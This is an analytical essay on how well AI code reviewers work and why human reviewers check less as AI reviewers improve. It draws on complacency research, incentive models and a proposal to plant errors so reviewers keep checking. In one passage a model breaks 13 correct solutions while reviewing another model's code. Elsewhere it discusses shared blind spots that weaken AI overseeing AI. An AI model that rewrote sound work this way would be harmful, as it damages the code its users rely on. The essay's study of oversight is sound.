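GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed solutions, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. Claude repaired 26 of the same 33. On Claude's ten failed solutions, each model repaired only three, and GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's correct solutions. A different model isn't always a better reviewer, although a reviewer that only comments would do less damage than one that rewrites the code.

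CRBugBench results also suggest this, since combining three reviews from different models caught slightly fewer bugs than combining three from GPT-5.6 Sol. Models from different brands may also share more blind spots than expected. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their accuracy.

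OpenAI faces this problem directly because the same underlying model writes and reviews code in Codex. The reviewer's comments led to edits at fairly similar rates on Codex-written changes (46%) and human-written changes (53%), so OpenAI concluded that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on Codex's work. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean, direct measure of this effectiveness, and that the two kinds of pull request may differ in other ways. OpenAI also watches for faulty code that its reviewer misses.

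I don't find the comparison very reassuring about shared blind spots. If Codex makes a mistake and then misses it in review, it leaves no comment, so the mistake doesn't affect either percentage. The reviewer could miss twice as many bugs in Codex's code as in human code and still have the same share of its comments acted on.

OpenAI's test on known bugs is more relevant and less reassuring. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex-written code, and its performance on Codex's code dropped faster when it had less time to think. Codex's bugs may just be harder to find, since Codex has presumably avoided the easy ones. But the test included only problems that an earlier version of the reviewer had raised and humans had confirmed, so it left out any bug that both versions would miss.

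## Why people check less when a tool is usually right

When an AI reviewer misses a bug, the people who read the change may still catch it. That depends partly on how closely they read, and a tool that is usually right gives them less reason to read closely. Psychologists were studying this problem decades before AI code review existed, mostly by having people monitor automatic systems in simulated cockpits and control rooms.

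### Complacency and automation bias

Definitions of complacency vary, but according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), most share three conditions: a person monitors an automated system, they do so less than they should, and performance suffers as a result. In code review, that means someone merges a bug that closer reading would have caught.

It is hard to decide how much monitoring is enough. Researchers have often avoided the question by calling people complacent if they missed a failure or noticed it too late. Like the outcome test for over-reliance, this means blaming people for bad luck. Merritt and colleagues also find this definition somewhat circular, because it defines complacency partly by its presumed result. Some researchers instead compare people's monitoring with an optimal rate, but few teams know enough about what their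 AI reviewer misses to calculate it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow wrong advice from an automated system. In the program that retries when a server refuses its request, a developer shows automation bias if they delete a sensible limit on retries after the AI reviewer wrongly calls it unnecessary. They show complacency if the limit is missing and they skim past the gap after the reviewer finds no problem. Bad advice at least gives the developer a specific claim to check, while a clean review doesn't draw their attention to the code that needs a limit.

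People can value a tool for saving them work without being complacent about it. Merritt and colleagues surveyed 475 people online, separately measuring how much they liked using automation to ease their workload and how they felt about monitoring it. The survey then asked how often they would check automated systems in various busy situations. Only attitudes to monitoring were significantly related to how often people said they would check, with a correlation of about 0.4 in magnitude. Because the situations were imaginary, the answers are weak evidence of what people actually do.

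### False alarms and misses

People learn to ignore a tool's warnings after false alarms. If the tool misses problems, they stop assuming that all is well when it gives no warning, and they go back to checking for themselves. When a tool often raises false alarms but rarely misses a problem, people can therefore ignore its warnings and still trust that nothing is wrong when it gives none.

This can easily happen when serious bugs are rare. The reviewer in the earlier example caught 60% of serious bugs and raised false alarms on 5% of sound changes. When 100 of 1,000 changes had a serious bug, 57% of its warnings were right. Suppose a more careful team has only 10 serious bugs in 1,000 changes. The same reviewer gives 6 correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so nearly nine in ten warnings are wrong. It gives 944 clean reviews, and only 4 of those miss a serious bug. Developers on this team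 have good reason to be tired of the warnings and to trust the clean reviews, even though the tool still misses 40% of serious bugs.

Developers also notice false alarms straight away, but a different person may find a missed bug weeks later and fix it without looking up the AI's original review. As a result, people often learn nothing from misses that should make them warier.

Prompt feedback may not be enough either. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) had 80 online participants judge whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels, with a recommendation from an automated assistant. Over 300 trials, the assistant's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants learned the right answer after every trial.

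Trust stayed roughly level in both groups while the assistant's accuracy changed. People who had started with the accurate assistant trusted it more throughout, even though by the end it was no better than a coin toss. Their accuracy also tracked the assistant's more closely, which suggests that they kept following it as it got worse.

The images were split 51 to 49, so participants had little to go on besides the assistant, whereas a developer can read the code. But developers get much worse feedback than these participants did. First impressions could mislead them too. A team that tries out an AI reviewer on short, self-contained changes, where Yang and colleagues found that recall is higher, may then trust it on long and tangled ones.

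### Attention goes to the other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency hurts performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

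For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and changes in the routine's reliability made no difference.

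That last result matters a lot for code review. The problem appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention. If people had stopped checking simply because they trusted the machine, it should also have appeared when they had nothing else to do. Merritt and colleagues therefore describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to manual ones. In eye-tracking studies they cite, people who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. Moving that display to the centre of the screen didn't solve the problem, so people can apparently have it in front of them and still not attend to it. Shifting attention to other tasks may even be sensible when the automation is very reliable.

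A developer's competing tasks are writing code, supervising agents and answering other people's questions. A developer with one diff to review and a free afternoon is in roughly the position of the participants who only had to monitor, while one clearing six reviews between meetings is much closer to those who were also flying the plane.

The comparison between steady and changeable routines also implies that a tool with obvious good and bad spells might keep people alert, but teams wouldn't buy one for that reason. Companies that improve their AI reviewers are making them more consistent, which improves the code but probably makes people less vigilant.

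### When the automation does more of the job

The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that the more of a task automation does, the better people perform and the lighter their workload while it works, but the worse they perform when it fails. The name comes from the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, trace the idea to a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies.

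The 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 when the automation broke down and people had to take over. Most of the participants were students, and the method counted only whether differences were statistically significant, so the correlations are a poor guide to how large the differences were.

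The trade-off was sharpest between systems that analyse information and systems that also choose an action. In experiments that compared the two kinds, more automation went with worse performance after a breakdown (a correlation of −0.90, from at most six experiments). An AI reviewer that comments on a diff only analyses information, but if developers treat a clean review as permission to merge, the tool is in effect choosing the action, even if its documentation says that a human decides.

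*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that found a milder version of the trade-off. In it, 204 students did simulated air traffic control. For half of them, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to work out which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the automation resolved the conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both versions failed on six of 30 conflicts.

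Students with the more powerful automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the aircraft conflicts it missed, but there was no significant difference in how many they resolved. Twelve seconds is a long time when two aircraft are converging, but a pull request can usually wait until tomorrow. In code review, catching the bug therefore matters more than catching it quickly, and the extra automation did no clear harm to the number of conflicts students resolved.

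Every three minutes, the students also rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation on a ten-point scale. When a student's workload rating was one point above their own average, their odds of catching the next conflict the automation missed fell by a factor of 1.75. An extra point of fatigue cut the odds by a factor of 1.40, but an extra point of trust was associated with odds 1.36 times higher. Students may have trusted the automation more as they got better at predicting when it would fail.

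So trust doesn't always make people worse at checking, though it would be rash to rely heavily on this result. An earlier study by Griffiths and colleagues, which used the more powerful automation, found that students responded more slowly to failures when their trust rose, and that workload had no effect. The 2025 experiment didn't reproduce either finding.

Researchers also dispute whether the lumberjack effect applies to experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator, and didn't find the predicted trade-offs. Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test. Before that dispute, Jamieson and Skraaning had questioned, in a reply to another researcher, whether it was practical to predict performance in any reasonably complex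 system from experimental data. They think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree.

Research on real-world skills outside control rooms hasn't settled the matter. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed findings on what drivers do when a car partly drives itself, with some studies finding that drivers looked away from the road much more.

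Studies of novices in simple simulations provide decent support for the lumberjack effect, but it is still an open question whether it holds for skilled people doing their own jobs. Software engineers are in the second group, so experiments on code review would be more useful than another cockpit study.

### Developers who start from an AI review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues ran an experiment with an AI reviewer that is now far out of date. They planted 48 faults, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic bugs, in 12 small programs. Then 29 developers, nearly all professionals, wrote 72 reviews.

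The developers did a third of the reviews from scratch. For another third, they started from a review by GPT-4, which the researchers had prompted with a single sentence asking for a detailed code review. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers had written this one themselves but told the developers it was automatically generated.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
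|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that drew a comment | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. They reported more issues than people working alone, but the extra ones were mostly minor, and they did not find more of the serious faults. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant, so the AI review did not clearly slow anyone down or save time.

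The 89% figure isn't good evidence of automation bias, because many of GPT-4's comments were correct, if trivial, and developers should keep correct comments. Developers who got the complete review were right to keep almost everything in it.

More worryingly, developers with GPT-4's help ended up with 50% of the planted faults, about the same share that developers found working alone. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the faults on average. If the developers with its help had also found half of the faults it missed, such as a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal, they would have ended up with about 71% (42% plus half of the remaining 58%).

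This calculation is rough because it mixes an average with a median, and because the faults GPT-4 missed were probably harder for people to spot too. But a shortfall of about 20 percentage points suggests that the developers searched less on their own. They still did some searching, since their reviews included an average of almost five issues besides the ones they kept from GPT-4. Developers working alone reported 7.7, though some of that difference must come from issues that GPT-4 had already listed.

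Developers spent at least as long on the job when they had an AI review, so laziness is a poor explanation. With the complete review, they spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes when they started from scratch. Tufano and colleagues suggest that they spent this time reading, understanding and double-checking the AI's comments. Their own comments also clustered on the lines that the AI had marked, whereas developers working alone commented on a wider range of lines and differed more from one another. This looks like the shift of attention that Merritt and colleagues describe, except that the competing task was checking the AI's comments.

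The finding that AI review didn't help people catch serious faults is out of date. Claude Opus 5 caught about 72% of the public bugs in CRBugBench. Those bugs aren't comparable with the ones planted in these small programs, but a current AI reviewer would very likely find far more than 42% of the planted ones. A developer who added nothing to its list could still do better than a developer working alone.

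Developers' tendency to focus on the lines a tool marks is more likely to have lasted, because it comes from how people behave. It may even have grown, since better comments give developers more reason to look where the comments point. But the experiment was small, and Tufano and colleagues say that it may have lacked the statistical power to detect real differences and needs replicating. It also tested developers who were new to the tool, so it doesn't show whether, after months of use, they would learn which kinds of bug the tool misses and look for them, or stop looking.

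### Developers who think AI wrote the code

Developers seem to become more watchful when they believe AI wrote the code they are reviewing. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to record where 32 practitioners from 20 organisations looked as they reviewed four short Python files. Humans had written all the code, but labels attributed some parts to a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. Each of those parts was labelled for some participants and not for others, so the researchers could compare how people read the same code with and without the label.

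People looked longer at the code with the label. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) more on a complex 25-line section and about 5 seconds (a third) more on a six-line section. The label made no meaningful difference for very short pieces of code.

Many participants said that they read the AI code more thoroughly, but the eye-tracking data didn't show this. Khojah and colleagues measured thoroughness by the length of the eye's jumps from one point to the next, since people who read line by line make shorter jumps, and the label didn't change that length. But jump length is a crude measure, because someone who reads the same ten lines twice has checked them more carefully without making shorter jumps. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't measure how many of them participants found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

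The extra time may not have come from suspicion. The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some went back and forth between the two to see whether they matched. People who saw the same code without a label had no prompt to compare it with, which could explain part of the difference in time.

The label also changed what some people looked for. Twelve of the 32 applied different criteria to the code labelled as AI, depending on what they expected AI to get wrong. A test manager trusted AI more than people to get the logic right, and so concentrated on code quality. A developer concentrated on logic because of a conflicting expectation about the same imaginary tool, that it would make logic errors the tests would miss.

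A participant with eight years' experience would glance at AI code for anything absolutely stupid and otherwise depend on the tests. This fits an earlier eye-tracking study, cited by Khojah and colleagues, in which reviewers who were told that a patch was machine-generated shifted their gaze from the code to the tests. So a developer can distrust AI code and still rely on another safeguard to check it, which could well be an AI reviewer.

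The eye-tracking results don't contradict the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, because a label that marks code as AI-written is a reason to be careful, while an AI review suggests that some of the checking is already done. When a coding agent writes a pull request and an AI reviewer passes it, the human reviewer gets both signals. Neither experiment tested that combination, although it is now routine.

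### How well the findings carry over to engineers

Engineers reviewing code have some advantages over people watching gauges in a simulator. They can study a diff for as long as they want, while a simulated malfunction calls for a response within seconds or minutes. They can also run the code or ask the author a question. They often know the system well, and they may have to repair it if they let a bad change through.

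Working at their own pace doesn't seem to protect reviewers completely, though. The developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues set their own pace and knew they were in a study of code review, but they still concentrated on the places the AI had marked. Reviewers have less freedom in a normal week, because the queue keeps growing and colleagues are waiting. If the workload result from Griffiths and colleagues holds for engineers, the large number of agent-written pull requests will make people miss more bugs even if their opinion of the AI reviewer never changes.

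Ownership could matter more than pace, but the experiments don't test it. Nobody in either code review study would have to maintain the code or answer for its bugs. A developer who is on call for a payment system probably reads its code more closely than a volunteer reviewing a maze generator.

It isn't always clear who is responsible for verifying AI-generated code. The participants interviewed by Khojah and colleagues were torn over whether it is the original developer or the reviewer. When an agent writes a change, the developer who submits it may not have read all of it. The developer may then rely on the reviewer to check it, while the reviewer may rely on the developer and the AI.

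The laboratory studies probably understate the problem in one respect. The air traffic students faced six failures in 90 minutes, and an alert sounded if they let two aircraft get too close. Suppose an engineer approves five changes a day after clean reviews, and 4.5% of those changes hide a serious bug, as in the earlier example. The engineer would encounter a hidden bug about once every four or five working days, and no alert would sound if they missed it. They could go months without any sign that they should read more closely.

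We can infer very little about engineers from the specific numbers in the simulator studies, such as the 20 minutes before complacency set in. The shift of attention is more likely to apply to them, since it appeared in cockpit simulations and, in a different form, among professional developers reading code. If it does, engineers should miss the most on the sixth review of a busy afternoon, in code that another team maintains, and much less on a risky change to their own system that they have set aside an hour to read.

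## When it pays an individual to stop checking

People can also check less even when they are attentive and don't trust the AI too much. Suppose a developer knows exactly how often the AI reviewer misses a serious bug and concentrates fully whenever they read a change. Reading still takes time, mostly spent on code that turns out to be fine. The developer may reasonably weigh that time against what they personally stand to lose if a bug gets through, and decide not to read.

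Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, wrote this comparison as a formula. A person can accept the AI's answer, which is right with probability P_AI, or work out their own, which is right with probability P_H. A correct answer is worth γ to them, a wrong one costs them β, and doing the work costs λ in time and effort. They accept the AI's answer if:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

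For example, a developer might judge a change correctly 90% of the time after reading it carefully, while the AI reviewer is right 85% of the time. Careful reading takes 15 minutes. If being right rather than wrong is worth two hours to the developer, the five-percentage-point improvement from reading is worth only 6 minutes, so they don't read the change. They should accept any reviewer that is right at least 77.5% of the time. If being right were worth ten hours, the same improvement would be worth 30 minutes, and they would read the change.

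Holstein and colleagues classify the decision not to read the AI's output as over-reliance, because the person accepts a less accurate answer than they would have produced themselves. But more training or a better explanation of the AI's limits wouldn't change the developer's decision, since they have already judged correctly that checking isn't worth it for them.

### Why paying for accuracy stops working

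An employer could try to make checking worthwhile by paying people for correct work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that this approach gets more expensive as the AI improves.

In their model, an AI gives an answer that is wrong with probability p. A person then chooses how much effort, e, to put into checking it, from 0 (accepting it unread) to 1 (checking it completely). If the answer is wrong, they catch and correct the error with probability q(e). Effort costs them c(e). An error gets through only if the AI makes one and the person misses it, so the share of final answers that are correct is:

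1 − p(1 − q(e))

The employer can see whether an answer was right but not how hard the person checked it. In the simplest case, q(e) = e, c(e) = e²/2, and the employer pays R for each correct answer. The person's average gain from each task is then:

R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

Extra effort raises a person's expected pay at the rate Rp, where R is the payment and p is the chance that the AI is wrong. It also raises the cost of effort at the rate e, the person's current level of effort. The person therefore increases their effort until e = Rp, or until they are checking completely. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a payment of 5 produces an effort of 0.5. If the AI improves and is wrong only 1% of the time, the same payment produces an effort of 0.05, and the employer has to pay 50 to get back to 0.5.

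| AI's error rate (p) | Effort when R = 5 | Errors that get through when R = 5 | R needed for an effort of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5% | 5 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 3.75% | 10 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.95% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.0995% | 500 |

In these units, the effort of checking an answer completely amounts to only 0.5, so a payment of 50 is a hundred times as much. Nearly all of that money goes to people for answers the AI would have got right without them.

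In this example, a more accurate AI can lead to more uncaught errors. When the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, people halve their checking effort, and the rate of uncaught errors rises from zero to 5%. As the AI improves further, uncaught errors decline because it makes so few errors, even though people have nearly stopped checking.

Yin and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond these formulas. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, and the person cares only about average pay, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. An employer could instead pay a bonus for high overall accuracy, check a random sample of answers, or reward people for agreeing with each other. The required pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero, although the proven minimum for the same kind of person grows more slowly, in proportion to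 log(1/p). Random checks don't help because errors are just as rare in the sample as in the rest of the work.

The result holds only if pay can't fall below zero. If an employer could fine people 50 for each error, it wouldn't have to pay them 50 for each correct answer. With a 1% error rate and an effort of 0.5, the average fine would be only 0.25 per task, which the employer could add to basic pay. Few people would accept a job with such fines, but losing a job or a promotion can be a similar penalty.

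Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described the original problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their research. Even when a person and a good AI would get the best results together, paying the person to stay vigilant can cost too much. A company may then delay adopting better AI, use the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

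Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes earlier theoretical work by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, in which improving an AI can hurt a firm if people then put in less effort. Sometimes the firm does better by leaving a decision to a person even if the AI would decide better, because having the authority motivates the person to pay attention.

### Paying people to find planted errors

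Yin and colleagues' solution is to add errors on purpose. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small, random share of tasks, ρ, and pays a bonus, b, each time someone corrects one. The employer knows the right answers to these tasks in advance. In the simple case, and with no other pay for accuracy, people choose an effort of:

e = ρb

The AI's own error rate, p, doesn't appear in this formula. If the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays a bonus of 10 for each one caught, effort is 0.5 whether the AI is wrong 10% or 0.1% of the time. Since people catch half of the planted errors, the bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per task. Getting the same effort by paying for accuracy would cost nearly 50 per task at a 1% AI error rate.

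In AI code review, a planted error could be a change with a known bug and an AI review that lists no problems. The human reviewer wouldn't know which changes were planted, so they would have a reason to read every change the AI passed.

Planting errors works only if people can't recognise them without doing the checking the employer wants. If every planted bug is an obvious typo, reviewers will learn to look for typos. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output or reusing past mistakes that people have corrected. Altering output makes it easy to produce many errors, but they may not look natural. Past mistakes are realistic, but the employer needs enough of them.

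They also estimated that the method could cut the budget needed for a given level of statistical precision by about 80% in a task using election survey data and about 70% in a task using protein data. But these estimates assume that people's responses to pay follow the simple formulas exactly, so they don't show how real reviewers would behave.

Holstein and colleagues tested incentives on real people, though they paid for independent work rather than for finding planted errors. They had 180 participants classify 30 distorted images with AI advice. One group earned £0.06 for each correct answer. A second earned £0.03 for each correct answer, plus a £0.03 bonus if they chose to solve the image themselves. A third earned £0.03 for each correct answer, plus a £0.06 bonus for solving an image themselves when the AI's confidence was low. Everyone could earn at most £1.80.

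The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the combined performance of people and AI. With the flat bonus, some people chased the reward at the expense of accuracy, which makes sense because it also paid them to work alone on images where the AI was better. People respond to payments for checking, but a badly targeted payment can make the results worse. These findings come from people labelling images for a few pence, so they may not apply to engineers reviewing a payment system.

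### Sudden changes in checking

In the simple version of the model, people reduce their effort smoothly as the AI improves. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show how behaviour can also change abruptly. In their model, a worker can do a task alone or give it to an AI, and then decides how much effort, s, to spend on verifying the AI's work. If they find an error, they redo the task themselves. A task given to the AI succeeds with probability:

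p_a + (1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

Here, p_a is the chance that the AI gets the task right, φ(s) is the chance that the worker detects an error if there is one, and p_w is the chance that the worker succeeds doing the task alone.

If a worker is slightly better off giving one task to the AI, they are best off giving it every similar task. A small improvement in the AI can therefore lead them to switch from doing all the work to delegating all of it.

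In the basic model, the first few minutes of checking are the most productive, so the amount of verification changes gradually. This assumption may be wrong for code, since a reviewer often has to understand a change before finding anything wrong with it. Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which a small amount of checking finds very little. In that version, the best amount of checking can drop straight from a substantial level to zero.

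Suppose reading a change in full takes 30 minutes and catches 80% of the serious bugs that the AI reviewer missed, while a 10-minute skim catches 5% of them. The developer spends ten hours on repairs for each serious bug that gets through.

If 7% of changes with clean reviews contain a serious bug, a full reading saves the developer an average of 34 minutes of repairs, so it is worth doing. If the AI improves and the share falls to 6%, a full reading saves just under 29 minutes and is no longer worth doing. Skimming saves only about 2 minutes in either case, so the developer stops reading these changes altogether. The improvement in the AI therefore raises the share of these changes that go in with a serious bug from 1.4% to 6%.

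When the developer stops reading, the company loses more time than it saves. If it loses 100 hours to each bug, its average loss per change rises from 84 minutes to six hours, and it saves only 30 minutes of reading. If the developer had to bear the full 100 hours, they would keep reading until the share of clean reviews that missed a serious bug fell to about 0.6%.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which better AI also hurts the institution through delegation. A worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Under the example's assumed numbers, an efficient worker who can't detect the AI's errors gets a payoff of 3.5 from doing the task alone and 3.1 from delegating it, so the worker doesn't delegate. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the payoff from delegating rises to 3.8, and the worker switches. The success rate of the work then falls from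 75% to 70%, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

If the worker and the institution gain and lose the same amounts, access to the AI never leaves the institution worse off than having no AI. The harm in the example also depends on the AI being worse at the job than the worker. It falls on workers who do the job well but are bad at spotting the AI's errors, while those who are good at checking tend to become more valuable.

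Time pressure makes the problem worse. Huang and colleagues found that when workers don't have enough time to do a task alone, some who would otherwise avoid the AI give it the task and don't check the result. A developer with a long review queue may be in a similar position.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people make less effort when they have better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whether each applicant was good enough at maths to interview. The applications were based on data from people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

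Some recruiters had no AI. The others received recommendations from one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was, and they practised on 12 applications before the 32 that counted. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy on top of their hourly pay, which averaged about $40.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
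|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted score, out of 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |

These figures adjust for differences between the recruiters. Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the 85% AI were less accurate than those with the 75% AI because they had "fallen asleep at the wheel". But the difference in correct decisions was tiny and could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference was larger on the score that also counted recruiters' confidence, but was only borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

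The evidence on time is stronger. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI, and the difference was highly significant. They also followed its advice less often. But they didn't click on significantly more of the applicants' information, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort.

There is less evidence that anyone stopped paying attention. Recruiters with the better AI, which was 85% accurate, spent almost as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while the weaker AI seems to have made people work harder. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was right more than 99% of the time spent about 19 seconds on each application, although a purely selfish person would have accepted its recommendation at once. They may have kept reading out of habit or professional pride, or because they were paid by the hour and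 felt they owed the client some effort.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out an even bigger problem with the usual lesson from this experiment. If accuracy was all that mattered, recruiters with the 85% accurate AI should have relied on it more. They could have been right 85% of the time by following every recommendation, but they were right only 74% of the time because they too often overruled it when it was correct.

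Collins also quotes a popular book's claim that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In the table, the recruiters with the better AI were right slightly more often. He doubts that the difference in accuracy between recruiters using the two imperfect AIs would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the difference in time and effort. He notes that the recruiters read different descriptions of the two AIs, including "a few mistakes" for one and "some mistakes" for the other, so the wording may have affected them more than the accuracy figures did.

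The experiment therefore gives decent evidence that people spend more time checking when they know their AI is weak, but very little that a company would get better decisions by choosing a weaker AI. Code review also differs from recruiting, where a person can do worse by overruling a good AI. A developer who finds a real bug in a change the AI passed has only improved the result, and the risk of wrongly overruling the AI is smaller because someone can usually test whether the suspected bug exists.

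### Risk compensation and moral hazard

Risk compensation means taking more risk because protection exists. A developer with an AI reviewer might submit larger changes, test them less, or merge them on a Friday afternoon, assuming the tool will catch any serious problem. This changes the work that goes into review, but the models of checking so far take the quality of that work as given.

Risk compensation can cancel out the benefit of a good tool. If 10% of changes contain a serious bug, an AI reviewer that catches 60% of serious bugs lets through bugs in 4% of all changes. But if authors get careless and 25% of their changes contain a serious bug, it lets through bugs in 10% of changes, the same share as for a careful team with no AI reviewer. The tool's recall would still be 60%, and it would catch more bugs than before.

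Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. A reviewer who approves a change unread saves half an hour, while the harm from a missed bug falls on the customers, the company and whichever engineer has to fix it at night. This can happen without any AI. Yin and colleagues model a case of moral hazard in which the employer can't see people's effort. In their model, good AI makes the usual solution, paying for results, much more expensive.

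The case of a developer working alone on their own product can help separate these causes. Most of the harm from a bug falls on them, so there is little moral hazard. But they may still write riskier code because they have an AI reviewer, and they may still stop reading changes when the risk is too small to justify the time. Planting errors in AI reviews would do little to prevent the riskier code, because it rewards only careful reading.

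Making people pay for the harm can reduce moral hazard only if it changes what they do. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a theoretical study of legal liability for AI errors, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) found that making the operators of AI systems liable can be desirable only if it induces them to monitor those systems. Similarly, blaming engineers for errors would not help if they have no time to read the code.

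### Engineers on a salary

Companies don't usually pay engineers for each correct review, so the payment R has to stand for everything an engineer personally gains by stopping a bug. An engineer who is on call when a change goes live may avoid being woken at night, and may also protect their reputation or chance of promotion. An engineer who reviews another team's code gains less, because the other team will probably have to deal with the failure.

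The reviewer's expected loss also depends on whether anyone connects the bug to the review. If people trace only one in five missed bugs back to the reviewer, a personal loss of 50 is equivalent to a certain loss of 10. AI review may weaken the connection further, since a reviewer can now say that the AI missed the bug too.

Deadlines make checking more of a burden. If a busy week doubles the burden of every level of effort, people in the simple model halve their effort, even though the AI is no better and the bugs are just as harmful. But AI can also make checking easier by explaining an unfamiliar change or writing a test for a suspected bug. Halving the burden would double people's effort, up to the maximum. So AI tools can encourage or discourage checking, depending on whether they reduce the work of checking faster than they reduce the chance of finding anything.

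The claim that employers would need to pay an unlimited amount doesn't apply well to salaried engineers. A serious outage can harm an engineer's career far more than the pay for one review would offset, so employers already have something like the fines that the model rules out. The simpler result, that effort falls as the AI improves, applies better because it requires only that the engineer's personal stake stay about the same while errors become rarer.

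Even that may not always hold. If the AI reviewer catches the easy bugs, the ones it misses may be subtle and harmful. If bugs become ten times rarer but each one does the engineer ten times as much harm, then under the model the engineer has no reason to check less. Engineers also rarely know how many bugs their AI reviewer misses, so they have to guess. In Huang and colleagues' model, people who overestimate the AI delegate even more when they shouldn't.

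These models leave out other motives: many engineers care about good code, and some like finding bugs. According to Wharton, professional norms alone aren't enough to keep people attentive when AI rarely fails. That is plausible over several years, but the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study kept reading throughout a short session, even when they knew their AI was almost always right. None of these studies followed salaried engineers for long enough to see whether such norms weaken.

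### When checking less is the right choice

A company should also want people to check less as the AI improves, unless errors become more harmful. If an error does the company 50 units of harm in the simple model, the best level of checking effort for the company is 50p, where p is the probability that the AI is wrong. That is 0.5 when the AI is wrong 1% of the time and 0.05 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

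Keeping effort at 0.5 with the better AI would cost 0.125 per task and prevent an average loss of only 0.025. Yin and colleagues prove that sustaining a fixed effort becomes impossibly expensive, and part of the answer is that most companies shouldn't try to sustain it.

The conflict between the company and the engineer also matters less as the error rate falls. Suppose the engineer's own stake in each error is 5, so they choose an effort of 5p when the company would prefer 50p. With a 1% error rate, together they lose about 0.1 per task because of this gap. With a 0.1% error rate, they lose about 0.001. But if a single error could cost the company 500, as a leak of customer data might, the best level of effort at the 0.1% error rate rises back to 0.5, and the engineer's low effort matters again.

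The company gains most when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Wharton's summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can then concentrate on the weak ones. In the earlier example, about 15% of clean reviews on the payment system missed a serious bug, compared with 4.5% on ordinary changes. Engineers who stop reading help-page edits and spend that time on payment code check fewer changes but probably catch more of the serious bugs.

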